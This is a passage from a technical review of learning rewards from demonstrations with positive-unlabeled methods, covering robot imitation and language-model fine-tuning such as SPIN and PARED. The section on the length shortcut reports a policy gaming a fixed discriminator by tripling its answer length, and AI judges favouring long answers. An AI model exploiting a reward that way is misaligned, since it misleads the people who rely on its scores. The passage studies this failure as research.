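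When several people have recorded demonstrations, an engineer can train the reward model without one person's demonstrations and then score them. If everyone's demonstrations are random draws from the same acceptable behavior, these scores should match those of new recordings by the people in the training data. New recordings are necessary because a discriminator that memorizes will give low scores to any recording it wasn't trained on. If only the left-out person's runs score low, the model has learned to treat the other people's style as a condition of success. This check is an inference from the definition of SCAR, not an established procedure.

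The check needs no class prior or labeled failures, but its results can mislead. Operators who trained together may all avoid route B, and a reward model that accepts everything also passes. Low scores may also reflect poorer skill, so someone has to confirm that the runs are acceptable. With six operators, as in robomimic, the check gives six results, however many runs each person recorded. The closest evidence comes from the scoring model of Kuhar and colleagues, but they also trained it on labeled bad demonstrations, and they tested how well it judged the quality of new operators' runs, not whether it accepted an unfamiliar style.

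### Choosing a model without labeled failures

Engineers also have to choose between reward models, such as ones trained with different learning rates. Researchers have tuned many published PU methods on validation data that include labeled negatives, which a real user wouldn't have. In a 2025 benchmark, Wang and colleagues compared 17 algorithms on four datasets using two criteria that need only positive and unlabeled validation data.

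The *proxy accuracy* is

2π · (share of positives accepted) + (share of unlabeled examples rejected).

Rejecting an unlabeled example is correct unless the example is positive. Accuracy is therefore the share of unlabeled examples rejected, minus the wrongly rejected positives (π times the share of positives rejected), plus the correctly accepted positives (π times the share of positives accepted). This equals the proxy accuracy minus π. Because π is the same for every model, the model with the highest proxy accuracy is, in expectation, the most accurate. The *proxy AUC* is the chance that a labeled positive ranks above an unlabeled example. It increases linearly with the true AUC, and computing it doesn't require the prior π.

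These criteria work fairly well on the benchmark, though some methods depend heavily on labeled validation data. On one version of the small photographs, the Holistic-PU method reached 82% accuracy when the researchers chose the model using true labels, but only 50%, the same as guessing, when they used either proxy. The best criterion also depends on what the engineer will measure. The variational method reached 85% accuracy when its model was chosen by proxy accuracy, but 66% when it was chosen by proxy AUC.

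The benchmark also found that earlier comparisons had been unfair to methods that assume separate collections, because they tested those methods on partly labeled pools, where the unlabeled set has a lower class prior. The fix is to put the labeled positives back into the unlabeled set when computing its loss. This raised the accuracy of the floored PU loss from 82.0% to 85.5% on one version of the photographs, and that of the unfloored loss from 66.2% to 77.2% on another. No algorithm was best on every dataset and measure, and some early, simple ones did well.

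The benchmark does not test biased selection, because every positive has the same chance of being labeled. The comparison includes the order-preserving method, LBE and *PUe*, which were all designed for biased labels, but tests them only on unbiased ones. *PUe* reached 77.9% on the first version of the photographs, but that result does not show how it would rank on biased demonstrations.

Both proxies assume SCAR because they use the labeled positives to represent all positives. The table shows the accuracy or AUC that each proxy implies for two models in the route example, with a prior of 0.6. One model gives both routes the same high score, and the other accepts only route A and ranks collisions above B crossings.

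| Model | True accuracy | Implied by 50/50 demonstrations | Implied by 90/10 demonstrations | True AUC | Implied by 50/50 demonstrations | Implied by 90/10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts both routes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accepts only A, ranks collisions above B | 70% | 70% | 118% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

With biased demonstrations, selecting by either proxy yields the model that scores a collision above a safe crossing. An engineer who corrected the training loss but tuned on held-out demonstrations would reintroduce the bias. Accepting route B raises proxy accuracy only if B makes up more than a quarter of the demonstrations. The impossible values of 118% and 1.2 are a warning, but only to someone who knows the prior.

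*PU-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does vary how positives get their labels. It ran 2,880 evaluations of 18 methods on eight datasets and measured how well the methods withstand selection bias. According to Wang and colleagues, however, it assumes validation data with true labels, so neither benchmark shows how well an engineer could choose a model from biased positives alone.

### What a fair test would need

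Most PU experiments take a fully labeled dataset and hide some of the labels. Bekker and Davis note that this allows controlled comparisons but doesn't match the reason for learning from PU data, and they call for real-world benchmarks. Testing a reward learned from demonstrations also requires true labels for behavior the demonstrator did not choose.

The test relies mainly on runs that someone has confirmed as acceptable, in styles missing from the training data. For the robot, these would be safe B crossings, kept out of both the demonstrations and the rollouts used for training. The test also needs failures in the same style, such as B crossings that clip the table. Without them, a model that accepts every run on that side of the room would get a perfect score. If the engineer uses B crossings to tune the model, the final test needs another style, such as a wide detour along the wall.

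The engineer should report results separately for each style, because an overall score can hide a failure in one of them. A model that rejects every B crossing can still accept 90% of the good runs in a test set with the demonstrator's 90/10 mix. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of independent runs. If the model accepts all 30 confirmed runs in a style, the engineer can be about 95% confident that it rejects fewer than 10% of such runs.

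Someone also has to think of the styles to include. Checking random rollouts helps, because early in training the agent may succeed in ways that neither the demonstrator nor the designer considered.

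## Recovering undemonstrated acceptable behavior in control and robotics

An engineer cannot establish that an undemonstrated route is safe from demonstrations and rollouts alone. They need other information, such as where an action leads, what experts do in other tasks, or a person's judgment of particular runs. Each addition replaces SCAR with a different assumption.

### Resemblance to the expert

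Many laboratories have a few careful demonstrations and a much larger set of runs of unknown quality, left over from earlier policies or less practiced operators. Offline imitation methods learn from both without running the robot during training. Most clone every recorded action but weight some more heavily than others. The weight acts as a reward, so a low weight on an acceptable action is another form of false negative.

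These methods usually assume that good unlabeled actions look like demonstrated ones. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022), or DWBC, trains a discriminator d on the PU risk, using the stored runs as unlabeled data. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives DWBC's weight for an unlabeled action as 1/(1 − d). If the discriminator scores route A at 0.99, route B at 0.2 and a collision at 0.01, as in the earlier example, the weights are 100, 1.25 and 1.01. If 30% of the stored runs take route A, 30% take route B and 40% hit the table, then route A gets 97.5% of the total weight, route B 1.2% and collisions 1.3%. A policy cloned with these weights would hit the table slightly more often than it would take route B.

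ISWBC, a related method from 2023, weights each action by its share of the demonstrations divided by its share of all the data. If those ratios were exact, the weighted data would have the same mix as the demonstrations, 90% A and 10% B, and the method would amount to cloning them. Any improvement must come from the discriminator generalizing to unlabeled actions that resemble demonstrated ones. *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Wang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) applies PU learning to whole runs. It repeatedly trains a classifier to find expert runs in mixed data, then clones the runs it finds. This does little to recover runs on the other side of the table, because the search starts from the demonstrations.

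*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) presents TAILO, a method that first tries to identify unlabeled runs that are safe to treat as failures. It trains one discriminator on the floored PU risk, with a class prior of 0.2, and ranks the unlabeled runs by their average score. It then takes the lowest 80% as "safe" negatives and trains a new discriminator c to separate the demonstrations from them. In the route example, the lowest 80% would contain all the collisions, all the B crossings and a third of the A crossings. A 40% cutoff would select only collisions if route B scored above them, but choosing that cutoff requires knowing the failure rate.

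TAILO's cloning weights partly make up for this because they look ahead. The weight of the action at step i is

W = Σ_j γ^j · exp(α · R(s_{i+j})), with R = log(c / (1 − c)).

Here s_{i+j} is the state j steps later, γ = 0.998 and α = 1.25. After the run ends, the sum repeats the last recorded state, which accounts for about 96% of the total discount factor at the start of a 20-step crossing. A B crossing that ends where the demonstrations end can therefore receive a substantial weight, even if its middle scores close to zero. The safe negatives reduce this effect. Half of them also end on the far side, so c would be about 2/3 there, but it would be near zero where the collisions end.

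Yan and colleagues tested how well their method, TAILO, handles missing steps. They used one expert run as the demonstration and mixed 200 more expert runs with a million steps of random movement as unlabeled data. They then deleted 5% to 50% of the steps in the mixture. TAILO's performance stayed largely stable, while that of two earlier methods often collapsed. However, the good unlabeled runs came from the same expert dataset as the demonstration, so resemblance to the demonstration was a better guide to quality than it would be for runs that used a different acceptable strategy.

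### Judging an action by where it leads

Yue and colleagues base selection on where an action leads. They assume that, in a state the expert never visited, an action that leads to a state the expert did visit is better than a random action.

1. Train a discriminator on states alone, ignoring actions, to separate the expert's states from the combined data.
2. Mark every state in the unlabeled runs whose score exceeds a small threshold as an expert state.
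3. Go back up to K steps from each marked state and select the actions that came before it, whatever they look like.
4. Clone the demonstrations and the selected actions together, but ignore a selected action if the expert also visited the state in which it occurred.

The demonstrations include states on the far side of the table, so the third step selects the B crossing that ends there. The fourth step then discards the beginning of that crossing, because the expert also visited the starting position and usually went left from it. The resulting policy can finish route B if someone places the robot halfway along it, but from the starting position it still takes route A.

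Yue and colleagues include the fourth step to keep conflicting actions from interfering with the expert's, and training became unstable and ineffective when they removed it. Cloning needs a consistent choice in each state, but a reward model can give a high score to two different actions from the same state. To learn a reward that accepts both routes, an engineer could therefore use all the selected crossings as positives, including their first steps.

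Their theory of recovery from unfamiliar starting states assumes deterministic dynamics, an optimal expert, and plenty of extra data in which a single action leads from a new start to a state where a demonstration begins. For behavioral cloning, the expected loss of reward can grow as |S|H/n, where |S| is the number of states, H the length of the task and n the number of demonstrations. With the extra data, it grows as √(|S|/n) if that is smaller. For 100 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, these are 1 and 0.1, ignoring constants. The improvement also requires that the expert's total reward vary little between starting states, because the bound multiplies the second expression by the size of that variation.

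The experiments cover 21 simulated tasks. Each has 1 to 25 expert runs and 1,000 low-quality runs, which for the walking tasks are random movement. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the expert. The table shows eight of the tasks.

| Task | Cloning the demonstrations | DWBC | ISWBC | Selection by resulting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walking | −15.6 | 23.4 | 27.1 | 62.7 |
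| One-legged hopping | 16.7 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 68.9 |
| Small maze | 3.6 | 22.0 | 9.9 | 72.3 |
| Large maze | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 39.8 |
| Hammering with a robot hand | 4.5 | 14.6 | 3.8 | 51.0 |
| Kitchen tasks ("complete" data) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 29.9 |
| Lifting, from camera images | 48.5 | 46.6 | 56.9 | 90.4 |
| Nut on a peg, from camera images | 2.0 | 11.5 | 13.2 | 37.8 |

Another method did better on only one of the 21 tasks, hopping. Scores rose as K increased and then leveled off, which suggests the added actions were useful. When Yue and colleagues cloned all the low-quality runs instead of the selected actions, performance fell. But most scores are far below the expert's, and the tasks measure recovery from unfamiliar states, not whether the policy keeps a second good strategy where the expert used only one.

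Selection by resulting state also misses good behavior that never rejoins the expert's path. If the designer accepts a mug on either of two shelves and the expert always uses the upper one, a run that ends at the lower shelf may never reach a demonstrated state. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs the two datasets' states to overlap somewhat and may fail where only the expert can reach the expert's states. The criterion can also select bad behavior. If a robot scrapes a table leg on route B and then reaches an expert state at the far side, the method selects the scraping action too.

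Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data*, judge actions by their resemblance to the demonstrations and by the rewards that follow. They found that DWBC's performance varied greatly with the share of expert behavior in the unlabeled data. Their method, ROIDA, trains a discriminator on the floored PU risk and uses log(d / (1 − d)) as a reward, with the discriminator's output d limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. It clones the actions whose reward exceeds a threshold. It also learns from all the data to predict an action's total future reward, and it steers the policy toward actions with high totals. An action on route B with d = 0.2 earns −1.4, but the demonstrated states beyond it can earn up to 2.2 per step. The agent can therefore learn to take route B if the path back to demonstrated states is short enough. Ghosh and colleagues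 report consistent results across seven simulated environments with different shares of expert data.

*Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (Yang and Pajarinen, 2025) uses PU learning to estimate which goals a robot can reach from a given state. The positives pair a state with a later state from the same run, and the unlabeled pairs match states with goals drawn at random from the whole dataset. The positives therefore never include a state and goal that can be connected only by joining parts of two runs. The classifier can still accept such a pair because its only input is a learned estimate of how many steps the goal would take, so an unrecorded pair gets the same score as a recorded pair at the same estimated distance. This assumes that the estimate is accurate and captures everything that matters for reachability. Sampling the likely reachable goals more often improved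 performance on six simulated manipulation tasks, by nearly 50% on one.

### Safety constraints from several tasks

A safety constraint is a rule about what a robot must not do, whatever task it is performing. Safe demonstrations don't show every safe behavior, so learning a constraint from them has the same gap as learning a reward. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) infer that a constraint forbids a behavior if the expert could have earned more task reward with it but did not choose it.

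Suppose the task reward depends only on speed. Routes A and B each take 20 seconds, and a route through a narrow gap beside a glass cabinet takes 12. If an expert always takes route A, that is evidence that the gap is forbidden, because the gap is faster. It is not evidence that route B is forbidden, because route B is no faster than route A. Her demonstrations therefore fit both a constraint that forbids only the gap and one that forbids everything except route A. Kim and colleagues observe that learning from one task typically produces an overly conservative constraint, which forbids everything the expert did not do.

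Kim and colleagues narrow the possible constraints by using demonstrations of several tasks in the same environment. If the same expert collects a parcel from a shelf on the right, she drives along part of route B. The constraint is the same for every task, so it cannot forbid that stretch of floor when the robot crosses the room. If other tasks would also be faster through the gap and she still avoids it, there is stronger evidence that the gap is forbidden. If each task's demonstrations covered a random 30% of the acceptable positions in the room, five tasks would cover about 83% of them. Kim and colleagues tested their method in simulated continuous control tasks.

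Instead of SCAR, this approach assumes that all the tasks share one constraint and that the expert does nearly as well as the constraint allows. If the expert avoids a fast, safe passage out of habit, the second assumption fails and the learner wrongly forbids the passage. If she has the same habit in every task, adding tasks strengthens the evidence for this false constraint. Varying the tasks also doesn't help with behavior that no task calls for, such as a detour along the back wall.

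The learned rule also depends on the features it uses. If the expert drives along route B with a parcel but would never do so with an open pot of soup, a constraint based only on position would allow route B in both cases. Fake-instruction training instead uses several tasks to supply reliable negative examples.

### Asking about selected rollouts

A person who checks random rollouts spends much of her time on attempts that any reasonable classifier would already label correctly. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* analyzes a learner that chooses which examples to ask about. The labeler confirms each positive example with a fixed probability ω and otherwise gives no answer. She never answers for negatives, so an unanswered example could be positive or negative. The paper gives an algorithm for the case where the learner knows the class prior π.

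1. Consider only classifiers that accept at most about a fraction π of a large unlabeled sample.
2. Draw new examples one at a time, and ask about an example only if the remaining classifiers disagree about it.
3. After each confirmation, discard every classifier that rejects the confirmed example. After a silence, change nothing.
4. Stop when the remaining classifiers disagree about no more than a fraction ε of the data, where ε is the tolerated error.

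The cap in the first step makes up for the missing negative labels. A classifier that accepts some failures can stay under the cap only by rejecting about as many acceptable examples, and this mistake is detectable if one of the rejected examples is confirmed acceptable.

In the route example, demonstrations of route A rule out every classifier that rejects it. With a prior of 0.6, two candidates remain, one that accepts only route A and one that accepts both routes. A classifier that accepted route A and the collisions would accept 70% of the rollouts and exceed the cap. The candidates differ only on route B, so the learner asks only about B crossings, and the first confirmation rules out the candidate that accepts only route A. If the supervisor confirms half of the good runs she sees, this takes two questions on average. The demonstrator's habits no longer matter, because the learner chooses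 which runs the supervisor sees.

The number of questions grows in proportion to ln(1/ε) · θ² · d/ω, apart from smaller logarithmic terms. Here d is the VC dimension, and θ, the disagreement coefficient, measures how quickly classifiers begin to disagree as they move away from the correct one. Finding enough positives at random takes about d/(πε) checks. Cutting the error from 10% to 1% therefore doubles the number of active questions but multiplies the number of random checks by ten. The advantage is smaller when θ is large, because the bound contains θ². It is an open question whether the square is necessary.

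If the prior is unknown, the learner starts with a cap of 1 and lowers it whenever too few of its questions get an answer. It also has to estimate ω first, which takes extra data in an amount that grows as 1/π² but does not depend on ε. For an agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, 1/π² is 10,000, so asking becomes practical only once the agent succeeds fairly often.

The paper gives theoretical bounds and reports no experiments. The bounds assume that some classifier in the family makes no mistakes and that no two examples are identical. The labeling model is also equivalent to SCAR, applied to the supervisor instead of the demonstrator. If she is unsure whether route B is allowed and never confirms it, the learner with a known prior cannot choose between its two candidates. The learner with an unknown prior would treat her silence as evidence that fewer rollouts are acceptable,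 lower the cap and reject route B. An engineer can reduce this risk by letting her answer "unacceptable" as well as "acceptable", which removes the ambiguity in her silence.

### Relabeling the robot's own runs

In interactive imitation learning, the robot runs its own policy and a person takes over when it goes wrong. This produces a few human corrections and many stretches in which nobody intervened. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) presents SeRA, a method for learning from those stretches. SeRA replaces the robot's old actions with what later versions of the policy would do in the same situation, because those versions have learned from more corrections.

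SeRA accepts a new label only if at least ten later versions exist and their predictions agree closely. It trains the policy to output any action no farther from the label than the robot's original action, rather than to match the label exactly. The original action therefore lies on the edge of the acceptable region. SeRA assumes that each such region contains an optimal action, which is weaker than assuming that the label itself is optimal.

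Li and colleagues compared several ways of using the robot's own experience, on simulated tasks with a simulated teacher. The policy outputs blocks of 16 actions, and the baseline learns only from blocks in which the teacher controlled every step. The table gives success rates when each method collected its own data.

| Training data besides complete human corrections | Pushing a T-shaped block | Nut on a peg | Three-piece assembly |
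|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 91.7% | 94.0% |
| All the robot's own actions | 41.2% | 69.5% | 65.4% |
| The robot's actions from successful runs | 52.6% | 83.8% | 87.0% |
| Later policies' actions, copied exactly | 70.5% | 75.6% | 89.3% |
| Partly corrected blocks, without relabeling | 71.0% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| SeRA | 79.8% | 96.2% | 98.4% |

Copying everything the person let pass made the policy worse on these tasks, so the lack of an intervention is weak evidence that an action was good. Copying only successful runs also did worse than ignoring the robot's experience, probably because a successful run can include poor actions. Relabeling also depends on the agreement check. In a separate test on fixed data, SeRA's success rate on three-piece assembly fell from 98.9% to 9.5% without the check, and to 36.3% when the policy had to match the labels almost exactly.

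On a real robot that picks up two tomatoes and puts them in a bowl, SeRA succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, the version without relabeling in 12, and the baseline in 8. All the methods had the same human feedback and 14 hours of training. The difference between 16 and 8 is unlikely to be chance, but a difference as large as that between 16 and 12 would arise by chance about three times in ten.

SeRA improves the robot's performance, but it would probably not preserve a strategy that the teacher does not use. The simulated teacher intervened whenever the robot's action differed from its own by more than a threshold, so it would correct a robot that set off along an equally good route toward its own route. Later versions of the policy would learn from those corrections and agree with one another, and SeRA would accept their labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that successive versions can share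 the same error. A person who intervened only when a run was heading for failure would let the robot finish by route B. She could then mark the completed crossing as acceptable, giving the reward model a positive example that the demonstrations lack.

### Demonstrations that are partly bad

Demonstrations can also contain behavior that the designer would not accept, which calls for the opposite correction. Wang and colleagues' 2023 adversarial method, which treats the demonstrations as unlabeled, outperformed GAIL on a four-legged walking task as the share of optimal demonstrations fell from a half to a sixth. Xu and Denil's method, which treats the agent's rollouts as unlabeled, did no better than GAIL on such data and sometimes worse, because it still counts every demonstration as positive. In *PN-GAIL*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) use confidence scores for a small part of the data and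 train a classifier to estimate the rest. They show that frequent poor actions can outweigh rarer good ones. Suppose a poor action with a confidence of 0.2 appears five times as often as a good one with a confidence of 0.8. An earlier method that weights demonstrations by confidence gives the poor action a total weight of 0.2 × 5 = 1, against 0.8 for the good one. PN-GAIL also counts each demonstration as a negative example, with a weight of one minus its confidence. The poor action then has a weight of 4 as a negative and 1 as a positive, and the good action has 0.2 and 0.8. Like the 2023 method, PN-GAIL can lower the reward for bad behavior in the demonstrations, but it does not protect a good route that is missing from them.

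## Language models trained to prefer demonstrated answers over their own

The false negatives seen in robots and simulated games also arise in language models. The demonstrations are reference answers written by people or a stronger model, and the rollouts are the model's own answers. Several training methods pair the two answers to a prompt and treat the reference as the positive example and the model's answer as the negative one. This works when the model's answer is wrong, but many of its answers are correct and just written differently, for example as a numbered list instead of a paragraph.

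Training a model to prefer demonstrated answers over its own often follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is behavioral cloning for text and raises the probability of each reference answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs in which someone has marked the better answer, and makes that answer more probable relative to the other. If engineers always mark the reference answer as better than the model's own, they avoid the work of comparing the two but don't check whether the model's answer was worse.

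### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, turned this pairing into a repeated procedure called SPIN. In each round, the current model p_t answers every prompt x in the training set. Training then looks for a new model p that minimizes

E[ log(1 + exp(−λ · (r(y) − r(y′)))) ], with r(y) = log( p(y|x) / p_t(y|x) ).

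Here y is the reference answer, y′ is the model's own answer and λ is a positive constant. The reward r(y) measures how much more probable the new model makes an answer than the old one did. The loss falls when reference answers gain probability relative to the model's own. The new model then replaces p_t for the next round.

Chen and colleagues proved that if p_t already produces answers with the same distribution as the reference answers, leaving the model unchanged minimizes the loss. If the distributions differ, there is a value of λ for which some change lowers the loss. SPIN is therefore a form of distribution matching, and an ideal round has the result

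p_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ p_t(y|x) · ( p_data(y|x) / p_t(y|x) )^(1/λ),

where p_data is the distribution of reference answers.

Suppose that 30% of the model's answers to a question are correct paragraphs, 30% are correct lists and 40% are wrong, while the reference answers are 90% paragraphs and 10% lists. With λ = 2, one ideal round produces 75% paragraphs, 25% lists and no wrong answers. The next round produces 84% paragraphs and 16% lists, and later rounds approach the reference mix. In the first round, the reward r is 0.92 for a paragraph and −0.18 for a list, although both are correct. If the reference answers included no lists, the first round would eliminate lists along with the wrong answers.

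The first round still helps a lot because it removes the wrong answers. In the experiments, SPIN started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT and used 50,000 prompts from the same dataset. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, with gains of 2.66 and 1.32 points in the first two. After two rounds, it scored higher than a model trained with DPO on about 62,000 additional pairs ranked by GPT-4. The reference answers came from dialogues generated by OpenAI's models, so SPIN was matching the style of an AI system rather than of people.

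One example in the SPIN paper is about how commuters in Southampton travel. The reference answer gives no current figures and names buses as the usual choice. The original model gave exact percentages, which Chen and colleagues suspect it made up. After one round of training, the model described the city's buses, trains and ferries without any percentages. That is a reasonable answer, but SPIN uses the improved model's answers as the negatives in the next round. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target distribution limits the model's performance.

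Two follow-up papers found that SPIN's scores become unstable after a few rounds, and each proposed a replacement. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the model Mistral-7B and proposed a method also called SPACE. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported results for Zephyr-7B and proposed T-SPIN. The table shows average scores on ten tests. The two papers used different sets of tests, so only rows for the same model are comparable.

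| Model and method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 48.4 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Mistral-7B, SPACE | 48.4 | 50.2 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, SPIN | 38.6 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN | 38.6 | 39.8 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 43.5 |

The same researcher led both studies, so the second is not an independent check, but the *SPACE* paper cites two other groups that had also observed the instability.

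Both follow-ups attribute the problem to the loss, which depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the model's answer is identical to the reference answer, the gap is zero whatever the model's parameters, so the loss is constant and provides no gradient. But long answers are rarely identical. When the two answers are different draws from the same distribution, the expected loss is still minimized only by leaving the model unchanged. With only one pair per prompt, however, training can fit accidental differences between two equally good answers, which could also make later rounds unstable. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

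SPACE scores the demonstrated answer and the model's own answer separately. With equal numbers of each, training maximizes GAIL's discriminator objective with D = p / (p + p_t), so the language model serves as the discriminator. Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal model matches the distribution of reference answers, and that training keeps the model there once it arrives. In the example above, SPACE would bring lists down to 10% in a single ideal round. It is more stable than SPIN, but both train toward the same distribution.

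T-SPIN adds a second comparison, which ranks the current model's answers above the original model's. The current model's answers are therefore the worse ones in one comparison and the better ones in the other, though the second comparison has a tenth of the weight in the main experiments. T-SPIN also removes the previous model from the reward. Wang and colleagues found that under SPIN, the answer with the higher reward was the less probable one in nearly half of the pairs, so the reward poorly predicted what the model would write.

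### A reward with eight inputs

SPIN's reward is hard to inspect because it is a ratio of two language models' probabilities. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, built a reward that an engineer can read. Their method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a separate AI model, five are the proportions of automatically extracted topics, and one is the length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A logistic discriminator takes these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, and learns to separate reference answers from the policy's own. The reward is log D, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. PARED refits the discriminator to recent answers as the policy changes.

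Two answers with the same eight numbers earn the same reward, however differently they are worded. The reward therefore cannot penalize some styles just for being absent from the demonstrations, in the same way that a classifier given only a robot's distance from the table cannot reject a route for being on the other side. It can still penalize a correct but much shorter answer, because length is one of the eight numbers.

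In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 reference answers, half for adults and half for children. Wiliński and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that already follows instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged each trained model's answers against the original model's on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged every pair twice with the order swapped, and Wiliński and colleagues excluded pairs on which its verdicts disagreed. The table shows how often the trained model won, so 50% means no improvement.

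| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 79.0% | not applicable |
| DPO, reference answers over own answers | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Maximizing the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Starting from the original model, preference training on reference answers over the model's own answers therefore did nothing useful, while SFT on the same reference answers worked well. Acceptable answers among the rejected ones may have contributed, but the experiment doesn't test this, because it neither varies how the reference answers were selected nor counts how many rejected answers were acceptable. Wiliński and colleagues do not attribute the gap to selection bias.

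After SFT, PARED's lead over DPO is modest. The 95% intervals are 83.0% to 88.2% for PARED and 78.9% to 84.7% for DPO, and they reflect only the limited number of test prompts, not variation between training runs or judges. Comparing PARED with the third row, where the two quality scores are maximized directly, tests whether learning from the demonstrations adds anything to those scores. It added nothing when training started from the original model. After SFT, however, maximizing the scores directly made the model worse than SFT alone, while PARED improved it. With another small model, Gemma 3 4B, maximizing the scores after SFT did better than PARED, reaching 75.9% against 61.8%, compared with 50.1% for SFT alone.

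Wiliński and colleagues also used the discriminator to choose among answers without further training. It could tell GPT-5.1's answers from GPT-OSS-20B's with an AUC of 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. But when it picked the best of 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, its pick beat a random one of the other 15 only 58.2% of the time. The researchers suspect that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much. The result also shows that telling two models' answers apart is a different task from ranking one model's answers by quality.

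### The length shortcut

PARED's reward became unreliable when Wiliński and colleagues started from the SFT model, fitted the discriminator once, and trained the policy against that fixed discriminator. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the reference answers averaged 532. On held-out data, the discriminator's AUC fell to 0.076, so it almost always scored the policy's answers as more expert-like than the expert's. The trained policy's win rate against the original model was 58.1%, compared with 79.0% for the SFT model.

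The fitted weights show how the shortcut worked. With length measured in units of 2,048 tokens, the adult discriminator had a weight of 2.57 on length and 2.75 on its square. If we ignore the interactions with other features, lengthening an answer from 532 to 1,480 tokens raises the log-odds of being expert by

2.57 × (0.72 − 0.26) + 2.75 × (0.52 − 0.07) ≈ 2.4,

which multiplies the odds by about 11. Nothing else about the answer has to improve.

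When PARED refitted the discriminator during training, the average length stayed near 648 tokens and the AUC near 0.54. Leaving length out of the inputs also worked, with the fixed and refitted discriminators giving similar win rates of 83.2% to 84.6% from either starting point. Even with refitting, PARED's win rate from the original model was only 72.1% with the length feature, compared with 84.6% without it.

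Wiliński and colleagues describe a similar problem in VARL, a method by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026). VARL combines an automatic correctness check with a discriminator that compares the model's answers with demonstrations. The discriminator's score controls how much reward a correct answer receives. When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied on their length and training became unstable; training was more stable with summarized features. The correctness check prevents VARL from rewarding a wrong answer for its style, but a correct answer that looks unlike the demonstrations can still receive less reward.

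RARO, by Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), trains a policy on reasoning problems without an automatic check of its answers. Instead, a critic compares the policy's answer with an expert's answer to the same problem, and the two models learn together. The critic's training data therefore contrasts the expert's solution even with correct solutions that use a different method. Wiliński and colleagues describe this setup but don't describe which properties the critic came to reward.

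An earlier method, *Inverse-RLignment* by Sun and van der Schaar (2024), is designed to keep the discriminator from learning who wrote an answer. Its positive examples are answers from the model after SFT, instead of the demonstrations, and its negative examples are answers from the model before SFT. Both sets come from versions of one model, which should remove some differences due to authorship. However, SFT also teaches the model the demonstrator's habits, so a style that the demonstrator avoided is likely to be rare among the positive examples too.

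### Style and the AI judge

Win rates can also be biased by style. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that AI judges favor longer or more polished answers even when the content is the same. Wiliński and colleagues accept that part of PARED's gain may reflect the judge's preference for a certain style or length. Length alone was not enough to win, since the model that wrote 1,480-token answers did poorly. But if the judge happened to favor GPT-5.1's layout or tone, the win rate would overstate the benefit of imitating GPT-5.1.

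Zhang and colleagues treat an AI judge's errors as a positive-unlabeled problem. People check only some of the judge's verdicts, usually on fluent or important answers, and the verdicts they confirm are the positives. The method represents each comparison by the direction from the losing answer to the winning one in a fixed numerical representation of text. It then matches some of the unchecked comparisons to the confirmed ones and reverses the judge's verdict on those that match poorly. The theory assumes SCAR, meaning that the confirmed comparisons have the same distribution as all the correct ones, although the paper describes human checking as selective. If reviewers seldom checked verdicts in favor of terse answers, the method could reverse some of those verdicts even though they were correct.

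Length is the only stylistic property for which these studies show an error in a learned reward, which favored answers that were too long. None of them measured the reward for correct answers in a style that the reference answers lack. The theory of SPIN and SPACE implies that such answers become rarer, but the published scores cannot show this, because benchmarks of correct answers don't measure how many good styles a model uses.

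### Findings that radiology reports leave out

Reference answers can also omit content. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write radiology reports from X-ray images. The training reports often leave out findings visible in the image. For example, a radiologist may not mention a slightly enlarged heart if the intensive care unit only wanted to know whether a tube was in place. A model trained on these reports learns to leave out such findings too.

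Two radiologists reviewed a set of images again, and Kobayashi and colleagues compared their findings with the original reports.

| Finding | Missing from the report when a reviewer saw it | Seen by a reviewer when the report did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) | 16 of 142 (11%) | 16 of 81 (20%) |
| Partial lung collapse (atelectasis) | 21 of 55 (38%) | 21 of 213 (10%) |
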